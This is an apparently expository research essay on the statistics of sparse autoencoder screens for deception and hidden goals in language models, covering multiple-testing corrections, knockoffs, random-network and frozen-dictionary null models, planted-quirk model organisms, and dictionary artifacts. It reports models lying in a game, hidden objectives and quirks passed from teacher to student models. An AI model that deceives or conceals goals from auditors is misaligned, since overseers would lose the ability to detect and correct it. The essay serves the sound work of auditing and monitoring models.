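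Correlation also makes error rates less dependable. Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to keep the false discovery rate at or below its target when the tests are independent, and under some forms of dependence. Candès and colleagues note that in practice the rate usually stays below the target for correlated tests as well. But the rate is an average over many hypothetical repeats of the screen. When the tests are strongly correlated, most repeats may produce no false hits and a few may produce a great many, and a researcher who runs the screen only once can't tell which of these happened.

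### Knockoffs

If latent A carries real information about deception and latent B is merely correlated with A, testing latents one at a time will flag both. Candès and colleagues use a stricter definition of null, under which a latent is null if it adds no information about the label once all the other latents are known, so B is null.

*Knockoffs* are a way to test for this. They are decoy variables that mimic the real ones but carry no additional signal. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, compare them to a negative control, like the solvent-only wells on a chemist's plate. Each latent gets its own control. The procedure has four steps:

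1. For each latent, generate a decoy without looking at the labels. The decoys must have the same correlations with one another, and with the other latents, as the real latents have. If B gets undeserved credit because it resembles A, then B's decoy should get the same undeserved credit.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the latents and all the decoys together. Each gets a coefficient, β for the latent and β̃ for its decoy.
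3. For each latent j, calculate Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|. A large positive value means the latent was much more useful than its decoy.
4. Choose a threshold τ and report every latent with Wⱼ ≥ τ.

The threshold depends on a symmetry. A null latent and its decoy are interchangeable, so either is equally likely to get the larger coefficient, and the sign of W is a coin flip. The number of latents with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many null latents have W at or above t. The *knockoff+* rule takes the smallest t for which

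(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

For example, if 30 latents score 0.2 or more and two score −0.2 or less, the ratio is (1 + 2) / 30 = 0.1, which meets a target of 10%.

The method needs no p-values, so it avoids the ten million shuffles. But the extra 1 in the formula means that a screen with a 10% target must report at least ten latents or none, which is awkward in a search for a single hidden goal. The method may also miss both of two near-duplicates, because each adds almost nothing once the other is known.

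### A test on film reviews

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The task was to tell positive from negative sentences in a set of 4,096 from film reviews. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, generated a decoy for each, and set a target false discovery rate of 10%. The resulting threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. Under the knockoff rule, this means that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

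Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of these latents "genuinely encode task-relevant information" and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 25% depends on whether the guarantee holds, and the claim about the other 75% doesn't follow even if it does.

The procedure limits false hits but not how many real ones it misses. A latent with a weak but real link to sentiment can easily score 0.1 and fail. The scores suggest that the rejected group contains some informative latents. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. Null latents should fall on either side equally often, so no more than about 180 of the positive scores should belong to them. That leaves a rough minimum of 152 informative latents, or 30%, since those with weak effects can also score below zero.

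About half of all null latents should score below zero, some by a wide margin, and the procedure relies on this to estimate its error rate. Negative scores therefore need no special explanation, though Enkhbayar reads the most negative ones, down to −0.445, as a sign of latents that are "actively misleading" for the task.

The selected latents had an average score 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rejected ones, which Enkhbayar calls well above the two- to threefold ratio usually considered meaningful. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same scores decided which latents were selected. Selecting the top quarter of random numbers from a bell curve gives a ratio of about 2 by the same calculation. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was also measured on the sentences used to train it.

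The most important doubt is whether the knockoff guarantee holds here. Knockoffs control the error rate if the researcher knows the joint distribution of the variables, because only then can the decoys be interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar generated the decoys from a Gaussian model, a multidimensional bell curve with the same averages and correlations as the latents. Real latents are distributed quite differently. One of the top three was active on only 5.2% of inputs and zero on the rest, whereas a Gaussian decoy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. Enkhbayar mentions the Gaussian stand-in in the abstract but writes in the introduction that the method does not assume normality.

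*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested decoys that matched only the averages and correlations of the original variables. These decoys controlled the error rate on three kinds of simulated data but not on two others. One of those two had many extreme values. In the other, only 30 of 100 variables were non-zero at a time, which is at least loosely similar to a sparse code. In *Knockoffs for the Mass*, Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) likewise found that the error-rate guarantee fails in simple settings when the model of the variables is too crude.

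However, Barber and colleagues prove that the error rate can rise only slightly when the estimated distribution is close to the true one. In simulations in *ARK* (2023), knockoffs built from an estimated distribution exceeded the target error rate only slightly, and only in a few settings. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) gives conditions under which Gaussian knockoffs control the error rate in very large samples even when extreme values are common, although the real signals then have to be stronger.

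None of this shows whether the rate in Enkhbayar's experiment was 10% or much higher. *Deep Knockoffs* describes a way to check. Researchers keep the real activations but invent labels that depend on a few latents they choose. They then run the whole procedure and count how many of the reported latents are not among the chosen ones. Repeating this many times gives the actual error rate for data with that distribution.

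Even if the 10% figure were sound, it would not carry over easily to a safety screen. The experiment needed more sentences than latents to estimate the correlations, so a million latents would require over a million labelled texts. Enkhbayar discarded the 98% of latents with the lowest average activation, and acknowledges that this may lose rare but important ones. A latent for a hidden goal that the model seldom acts on would probably be among those discarded.

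A latent can also be informative about a label without having much effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used Benjamini–Hochberg to select latents, then intervened on prompts they had not used for the selection. When the model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the contrast, but across four models, sets of latents chosen by correlation also had smaller effects when removed than sets chosen by directly estimating the intervention's effect.

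### Why artifacts pass

All of these corrections deal with false discoveries in the statistical sense, which are latents that seem associated with the label only by chance. They don't address false hits in a safety screen that have a real association with the label, such as artifacts.

The medical screen shows how large the gap can be. One latent responded to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and predicted 68 later diagnoses. Scarring of the liver can cause both the fluid and some of the later diseases. When Holland and colleagues adjusted for other latents and for patient characteristics such as age and smoking, the ascites latent lost 54 of its 68 associations. Of all 4,463 associations that had passed the Bonferroni threshold, only 1,198, or 26.8%, remained after the adjustment. Most of the rest were real associations, given how many had replicated at other sites, but they weren't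 independent signs of disease.

The same thing happened with the "reasoning" latents that Ma and colleagues studied, many of which responded to a few words typical of reasoning. The team ranked latents by the size of the difference between reasoning and other text, and two other measures gave consistent results. The difference was real each time, because those words are more common in reasoning.

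Collecting more data makes this worse. Suppose a position latent is 0.1 standard deviations more active on deceptive texts, because they are slightly longer. With n texts of each kind, the expected test score in standard errors is

z = 0.1 × √(n / 2)

With 100 texts of each kind, z is 0.7, too low to distinguish the latent from noise. With 10,000 of each, z is 7.1, above the Bonferroni threshold of 5.3 for a million latents. Choosing the latent on half of the texts and retesting it on the other half wouldn't help, because the deceptive texts are longer in both halves.

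## What a screen reports when there is nothing to find

Running the pipeline on something that lacks the property can expose false hits that come from the pipeline itself, which more data can't do. Anything the pipeline finds in such a run must have a source other than the property. Chemists make these runs before they test any compounds.

### Controls and the Z′-factor

An assay needs a *negative control*, which should have no effect, and a *positive control*, which should have a strong one. In the bacterial screen described earlier, these were the wells with only solvent and the wells with a known inhibitor. Before a screen begins, the laboratory runs plates that hold only controls to check that the two groups of readings are far enough apart. If they overlap, no threshold will cleanly separate active compounds from inactive ones.

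The usual measure of separation is the *Z′-factor*:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the solvent-only wells average 1,000 units of light with a standard deviation of 50, and the inhibitor wells average 200 with a standard deviation of 30, then Z′ = 1 − 3 × 80 / 800 = 0.7. Nearly all solvent-only readings lie above 850 and nearly all inhibitor readings lie below 290. The gap between 290 and 850 is 70% of the distance between the two averages.

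A perfect assay would score 1, and a score of 0 means the two bands just touch. Laboratories usually ask for at least 0.5, which puts the two groups' averages at least 12 standard deviations apart if both groups are equally spread out. The wide gap helps because a large screen often measures each compound only once, and even rare stray readings add up over several hundred thousand wells.

The Z′-factor would be a poor measure for latents. It treats three standard deviations from the mean as the edge of each group, which is reasonable for bell-shaped readings, but a latent is zero on most texts and occasionally large. For example, a latent might have strength 10 on 20% of deceptive texts and zero on all other texts, deceptive or honest. Its average on deceptive texts is 2, with a standard deviation of 4, so Z′ = 1 − 3 × 4 / 2 = −5. A chemist would reject an assay with that score. But every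 text that activates the latent is deceptive, so it would make a good alarm, although it would miss 80% of deceptive texts.

The strength of the latent makes no difference here. If it is active on a share p of deceptive texts, always at the same strength, and never on honest ones, then

Z′ = 1 − 3 √((1 − p) / p)

and it must be active on at least 97% of deceptive texts to reach 0.5.

The formula can also overrate a latent. If a latent is active on one honest text in 200, there is an 85% chance that a set of 32 honest control texts will include none of the texts that activate it. σ₋ is then zero, and the latent appears never to activate on honest text, though it would raise 5,000 false alarms on a million honest texts. Replacing averages with medians, a common remedy for extreme values, doesn't help because the median of a mostly inactive latent is zero in both groups.

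Averaging over many texts helps because averages are closer to bell-shaped. The latent with a Z′ of −5 reaches 0.5 if each reading is an average over 144 texts. So the Z′-factor could work for a screen that compares whole datasets or models. For a monitor that judges single texts, a more useful measure is the share of deceptive texts the latent catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### A plate of known nuisance compounds

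A high Z′-factor shows only that an assay separates its two controls well. Neither the solvent nor a well-chosen inhibitor fluoresces or poisons cells, so the assay can still be vulnerable to artifacts from test compounds that do.

Hu and colleagues assembled a set of 103 known nuisance compounds, the "CONS" of their title, to find out which artifacts an assay is prone to. A laboratory can buy the set on a ready-made plate and test it in a new assay before screening the real library. Hu and colleagues reason that a good library needs at least 250,000 compounds to yield a few real hits, so 50 to 100 ordinary compounds should contain essentially none. If a dozen of the 103 score as hits, those hits almost certainly reflect weaknesses in the assay.

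The set covers many kinds of interference, each of which calls for a different fix. Five of the compounds form clumps in solution that interfere with proteins. One of these, the antifungal clotrimazole, inhibits three unrelated enzymes this way. Detergent breaks up the clumps, so an assay in which these five are active probably needs more detergent. Other compounds decay in the storage solvent into contaminants that give a signal. Three are metal salts, included because traces of metal can look like a drug. For example, palladium contamination produced false hits in an assay for the cancer protein KRAS. For assays on living cells, the set includes seven approved drugs, such as the antidepressant sertraline, that disturb cells at typical screening concentrations.

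A hit from the plate still needs interpretation. Two compounds in the set inhibit a wide range of kinases, a large family of enzymes, so their hits in a kinase assay may well reflect real inhibition.

An interpretability team could assemble a similar set, though this is an inference, and no such set seems to be in general use. It would contain latents already known to track text position, a particular punctuation mark, compliance with instructions or a single word such as "wait". The team would run its deception screen on these first. If the position latent ranked in the top 200, the team would need to match the deceptive and honest texts for length before examining the other high-ranking latents.

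### The dead salmon and the random network

Researchers can also replace the whole object of study with a *null model*, a system known to lack the property they are looking for. The score the pipeline gives the null model is the pipeline's *noise floor*.

The best-known null model is a dead salmon, described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In 2009, researchers put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. They used the standard analysis of the time, testing many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

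The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, setting its weights to random numbers so that it has learned nothing. The paper feeds it 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the activations over each sentence, and looks for correlations between the main directions of variation at each layer and whether the review was positive. Several correlations have p-values below 0.05. The paper omits the multiple-testing correction on purpose and notes that these weak correlations would probably not survive one.

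A simple probe on the same activations also predicts the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. This is probably because a random network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different activations, so the probe can learn which ones go with praise. The probe is using real information about the text, but that information was already in the input and BERT only passes it along.

Chance is the wrong baseline for a probe, because a probe can beat chance even on a random network. Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on a trained model and 70% on a random one. At most 10 of the 30 points above a coin flip depend on the model's training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that in probing, testing against random networks removes some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

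Twenty random networks can be enough to test a single claim about the pipeline's overall result, such as "this model has more deception latents than a random one". The smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, just under 0.05. A million-latent screen needed ten million shuffles because it tested a separate claim for each latent.

### Label scores on trained and random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this idea to dictionaries. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions:

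- The ordinary trained model.
- The model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals. This includes the *embeddings*, the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input.
- The same, but with the original embeddings (and the matching output weights) left in place.
- The model as it was before its first training step.
- A noise control. This is the trained model, but each token gets a fresh random vector every time it occurs, so "dog" never enters the model as the same thing twice.

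Llama 3.1 70B then wrote labels for 100 latents from each dictionary and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Dictionaries trained on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two model sizes the team tested. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse relative to the trained ones, and earlier work on a one-layer model had found a clear gap between trained and random versions.

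One latent from a randomised model was active on the token "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name Hans Christian Andersen. Another was active on "small". Latents like these are easy to describe, and a scorer with a good description can easily pick out the right tokens, so a high label score is no sign that the model has learned a concept.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, they took the excerpts that activated it most and calculated pₜ, the share of its total activation that fell on token t. The spread over tokens is the entropy

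H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

With base-2 logarithms, a latent that is active only on the token "small" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but it tended to be lower in random models, where the latents didn't become more complex in later layers.

High entropy alone does not indicate quality, since the noise control had the highest entropy and the worst labels. The trained model differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and good label scores. These latents responded to many different tokens, yet a short description still covered them. A safety screen could check its hits for this combination, but the team calls the entropy analysis preliminary, and a genuine latent for a secret password would fail the check.

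Label scores depend heavily on how researchers produce them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) varied the scoring pipeline in four ways on two models and found that the scores don't just reflect stable properties of the latents. Researchers therefore can't apply a noise floor from one laboratory's pipeline to another's.

### Are the latents of a random network about something?

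A dictionary trained on a random network may still capture something real, because the network preserves structure that was in its input.

The mathematics is simple for a single layer. Suppose a text has a sparse code z, for example a list of which words are present, and the embeddings turn it into Dz, where each column of D is the direction for one word. A random layer multiplies this by a matrix W:

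W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions are now the columns of WD instead of D, but the sparse code z is the same, so a dictionary can still recover it. Real networks are not linear, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, the structure seemed to survive a nonlinear random network too. In some of these experiments the output looked even sparser than the input, so the network may also add apparent structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added structure matters more in a full-size model.

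A latent that responds to the word "small" in a random network is a true hit if the claim is that the activations carry information about that word, but a false hit if the claim is that the model has learned a concept of size. A latent that responds to the word "lie" could also appear in an untrained network and get an excellent label score.

Heap and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen latents, whereas a safety screen selects the few at the top, so their experiment doesn't show that trained models lack better latents, and they don't claim it does. To apply this null to a screen, a team would have to run the entire screen on a random network and count how many latents pass, using a score as the threshold rather than a fixed number of latents. If 200 passed in the trained model and 150 in the random one, most of the 200 would probably need no explanation beyond the words in the texts.

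### Dictionaries that barely learn

Comparing a trained model with a random one shows whether the model's training mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined whether training the dictionary mattered.

One experiment tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200, in a space of 100 dimensions, and some directions occurred far more often than others. Each autoencoder had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four reached an *explained variance* of about 71%, meaning their squared error was 29% of what it would be if the autoencoder always guessed the average. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43%.

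Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent ones. This is less surprising given the frequencies the team chose, since the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity. A dictionary can do quite well by getting those right, even if it gets the rest wrong. This is a problem for a safety screen, because a hidden goal that a model seldom acts on would be among the directions the dictionary gets wrong.

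The setup may be unfair to the dictionaries because its directions occur independently, unlike concepts in text. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them while the other three found almost none, so the result depends a lot on the artificial data. It still shows that a dictionary can reconstruct well when most of its directions are wrong.

For real models nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three that they prevented from learning properly:

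- *Frozen decoder.* The latents' directions are random and never change. Only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, can learn.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- *Frozen encoder.* The weights that determine when a latent is active are random. The dictionary learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

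The paper's introduction reports that these baselines "match" fully trained dictionaries, and gives four pairs of numbers. No single baseline produced all four. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
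| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The introduction's figures for reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from the soft-frozen decoder, while those for probing (0.69 against 0.72) come from the frozen decoder. The introduction also reports label quality of 0.87 against 0.90 without naming the baseline. In the detailed results, the soft-frozen dictionary scores 0.88 for label quality. The frozen encoder does far worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

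### How frozen is soft-frozen?

The soft-frozen decoder accounts for the most striking numbers, and its constraint is loose. Each latent can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. That is a large turn in the 2,304-dimensional activation space, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A latent that turns the full 37 degrees can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting one, so it can end up pointing largely towards a real feature it initially had no relation to.

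Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, if a feature's direction is arbitrary, the chance of it lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Soft-frozen latents therefore can't match features closely, but they may still have learned something, since a cosine of 0.6 is thirty times the typical value for random directions.

Their second answer is an experiment with tighter limits. At a cosine of 0.95, or 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.69, while causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. This is stronger evidence, though 18 degrees still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a new direction.

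The fully frozen decoder avoids the objection, and with it the measures give different results. In probing, its random directions do nearly as well as trained ones. The test picks the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that among so many, some will correlate with the concept by chance. Success at probing with one latent is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has learned the model's features.

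Causal editing holds up better than the introduction suggests. In this test, researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The trained dictionary's 0.72 is well above that level, while the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely above it. At layer 19, the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51, so the trained dictionaries had hardly any success for the baselines to match.

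The word "match" also overstates the statistical results. In 30 comparisons on two models, with three training runs each, the fully trained dictionaries had significantly better explained variance in all 30, better probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20. With only three runs, the comparisons that showed no significant difference aren't good evidence of equality. The paper's more careful conclusion, that passing these tests isn't enough to certify a dictionary, is well supported. The paper recommends training the three frozen baselines alongside any new type of dictionary and comparing them one measure at a time.

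A latent that reappears in a second dictionary is not necessarily real, because even two dictionaries of 73,728 random directions would resemble each other a little. The best match for a typical latent would have a cosine of about 0.09. For this reason, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares similarity scores with a random-dictionary null. When dictionaries were trained with too little compute, their similarity could stay within 1.5% of the null even though reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.

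### Are the benchmarks themselves reliable?

Researchers choose dictionaries for a screen partly by their benchmark scores, most of which come from a suite called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of SAEBench's tests.

The simplest check was to run each test five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation s of the five scores then gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level, about 3.93 × s. Some of the results were:

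| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Label quality | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of probing and found a gap of 0.029 between trained and frozen directions. A single run of each could not have reliably detected a gap this small. They averaged over three training runs, but the gap was still not statistically significant. The 113-dataset version would be a more sensitive test of whether random directions do as well as trained ones.

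Chanin also tracked scores while dictionaries were being trained. Scores on two tests fell as training went on when each test removed 500 latents, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. The first test, *targeted probe perturbation*, checks whether removing latents tied to one class, such as a profession, damages the probe for that class more than the probes for others. The second, *spurious correlation removal*, starts with a deliberately biased probe, for instance one trained on data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the latents for gender. Scores on this second test fell even at the usual setting of 10 latents in two of four dictionaries.

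Chanin also ran a check on artificial data with 16,384 known features, which allowed proper controls. These were a perfect dictionary built from the true directions and dictionaries with random or shuffled weights. Spurious correlation removal was negatively correlated with the ground truth when it removed many latents. Chanin recommends against evaluating dictionaries with either of these two tests.

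This last check could not be applied to label quality because artificial features have no text to describe. Label quality is one of the more repeatable tests in the table, but that offers little reassurance when trained and random models can get similar scores.

Even good tests did not reliably detect small differences. Chanin trained four close variants of one design, three times each, and could distinguish them with any confidence on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

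### Planted quirks as positive controls

A screen that finds nothing in a null model might be unable to find anything, so it also needs a positive control. In interpretability this is usually a *model organism*, a model that researchers have trained to have some odd behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of them from two small open models for *The Model Organism Lottery*. Some made false claims about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters.

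They tested sparse autoencoders on 12 of these models, all based on Gemma 3 1B with either the food or submarine quirk. For each model, they ran 50 prompts on general topics and took up to 150 latents whose activation had risen most compared with the original model. A language model that had been told what the quirk was then judged from the latents' labels which were relevant to it. The score was the share of active latents judged relevant.

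To get a noise floor, the team swapped the judges, so that the judge for submarines read the latents of the models that favoured Italian food, and vice versa. Any latents marked relevant had to come from something other than the quirk, such as a lenient judge or vocabulary shared by the two topics. The swap gave seven control scores for each floor, and the team set the floor at the 95th percentile of a distribution fitted to them.

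One of the 12 models, a submarine model, scored above its floor (0.062 against 0.057). The best food model scored 0.070, below its floor of 0.075. Without the floor, a researcher could have reported as a finding that 7% of the top latents were related to Italian food.

Even the one success is doubtful. A model with no detectable quirk has a 5% chance of scoring above a floor set at the 95th percentile. If 12 such models have independent scores, the chance that at least one does so is 46%. The floors are also unreliable, since seven scores are very few for estimating a 95th percentile. Szablewski and colleagues note that some floors were above every control score and others were below several.

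The quirks left traces in the activations on unrelated text. *Activation oracles*, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, answered correctly 41% of the time on average across the trained models, while the highest noise floor the team measured for them was 6.4%. So the failure lies somewhere in the screen. The team tried only one dictionary, a ready-made one with 16,384 latents at one layer, and took its labels from a public database. A better dictionary might have done well.

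The screen worked better when the prompts were on a subject related to the quirk. On military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models cleared their floors. On food prompts, only one of the seven food models did, and on only one of two measures. An auditor who doesn't know the quirk wouldn't know to use these prompts. The screen for planted objectives described earlier used texts about the objective, which may be part of why it did so well.

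The prompts on the right subject also exposed a weakness in the noise floor. When the team ranked latents by activation alone, without comparing models, the original Gemma model cleared the floor too, even though it has no quirk. This happened because latents about ships and weapons are naturally active on a military prompt. A second null model revealed the problem, which swapping judges could not have done.

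Positive controls can be too easy to detect. In an assay, for example, a very strong inhibitor can give a good Z′-factor without showing that the assay would detect a weak one. Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train models to show the same quirk about equally often, and found that some of the models were much easier to interpret than others. They also trained fresh models on the first models' answers, which passed the quirk from teacher to student. Activation oracles were right only 16% of the time on these students. A tool that succeeds on planted quirks of one kind may therefore fail on a behaviour that arose in another way.

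### Which null answers which question

Each null model removes something different, so each supports a different claim. The pairing below is partly an inference from the experiments above.

| Null | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffled "deceptive" and "honest" labels | Is the latent associated with deceptive texts beyond chance? |
| Fresh noise in place of each token | Can the pipeline give good scores when words carry no consistent signal? |
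| Random model weights | Did the model have to learn anything for this result to appear? |
| Random, frozen dictionary | Did the dictionary have to learn anything? |
| The model before further training | Is the hit connected to what the further training changed? |
| Models with a different planted quirk | Would the pipeline report this behaviour in a model that lacks it? |

A latent for the word "lie" would match the real labels better than shuffled ones, because deceptive texts probably contain that word more often, but such a latent could also exist in a random network. Claims about steering need to be tested against random directions, and claims about circuits against random circuits.

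The last row comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is the hardest to fill for deception in general. It requires a capable model known not to deceive, and all 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once in their game. A random network doesn't deceive, but it also lacks grammar and knowledge of the world. A "deception" latent that appears only in the trained model could therefore reflect deception, grammar or world knowledge.

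## Artifacts created by the dictionary

A dictionary can beat every null model and still misrepresent the features of the model under study, because the code with the lowest training loss may not match those features. The resulting artifacts recur on new texts.

### Feature splitting

The sparsity penalty causes *feature splitting*, in which one concept is spread over several latents. Suppose a model has orthogonal unit directions p for punctuation, c for commas and s for full stops. The activation is p + c on a comma and p + s on a full stop.

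- With latents for p, c and s, each token needs two active latents of strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ.
- With one latent along p + c and another along p + s, each token needs one active latent of strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, so the second has the lower loss, even though it has no general punctuation latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the missing general category may be the one that matters for the model's behaviour.

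In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a mild case in a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best k latents for a concept and checked whether it became much more accurate when they added one more, as it did with the second latent for the letter L.

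If the dictionary splits a concept into two latents, they are easy to find and combine, but a screen that ranks latents one at a time can miss a concept split into 50. Suppose a single deception latent has strength 1 on every deceptive text and 0 on honest ones. If the dictionary instead splits it by topic into 50 latents, each active on 2% of the deceptive texts, the difference in average activation falls from 1 to 0.02 for each latent. All 50 could then fall below the cut-off, and the screen would report no deception latents.

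### Absorption

In *absorption*, the dictionary still has a general latent, but it doesn't activate in certain cases where a more specific latent is active. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary can add the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leave the general latent off. As before, this means one fewer active latent.

Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect in artificial data with four known features and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 still had the right direction, but it was inactive whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. This fits Dorrell's theorem about nested concepts, since neither latent is now limited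 to cases where the other is active.

The team found the same pattern in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to track words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly on that word, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once the team had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

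Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing a dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025) extended their measure to include partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature, which the original had missed.

In an audit, absorption mainly causes missed hits. A "deception" latent might respond to most lies but not to lies about test results, because a narrower latent has absorbed those. The label wouldn't reveal this gap, since the explainer model writes it from texts on which the latent is active. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude more generally that an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent.

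Absorption can also produce a false hit. If a latent labelled "test results" contains part of the deception direction, steering with it may make the model lie about many different topics. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model has a special mechanism for lying about tests.

### Hedging

Splitting and absorption occur only when the dictionary has room for the specific latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when there is too little room, a latent can pick up part of a second, correlated feature that has no latent of its own. The reconstruction error causes this effect, which the paper calls *hedging*.

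In one example, the model has two features at right angles and the dictionary has a single latent. Feature 1 occurs alone 30% of the time, both features occur together 10% of the time, and feature 2 never occurs alone. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 reconstructs that feature perfectly when it occurs alone but misses feature 2 when both occur, for an average squared error of 0.1. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards feature 2 adds a small error when feature 1 occurs alone but greatly reduces the error when both occur. The average falls to about 0.07, so training favours the mixed latent.

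If two features rarely occur together, the latent for the first includes a negative amount of the second. Suppressing that latent therefore adds some of the second feature. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated and each could occur without the other.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now gets its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new directions and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. The result was above zero at every dictionary size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher at 4,096 or fewer.

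Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so an auditor can't avoid both by choosing the right size. Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption by requiring small subsets of the latents to rebuild the activation on their own. But each subset acts as a narrow dictionary, so hedging increases.

Hedging is a source of false hits in a safety screen. If deception in the training text often involves money and the dictionary has no latent for deception, the money latent may contain a little of the deception direction. With enough texts, it would then pass a test for association with deception even if the deceptive and honest texts mention money equally often. Steering with it at high strength would also add a noticeable amount of deception.

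### Dependence on the random seed

Dictionaries trained from different random seeds often learn different latents (Paulo and Belrose 2025, cited by Korznikov and colleagues). One likely reason is that different dictionaries can have nearly the same loss. Suppose the concepts of forged invoices and forged signatures are equally common and equally strong, and the dictionary has one latent left. Giving the latent to either concept lowers the loss by the same amount, so the random starting weights determine which one gets it.

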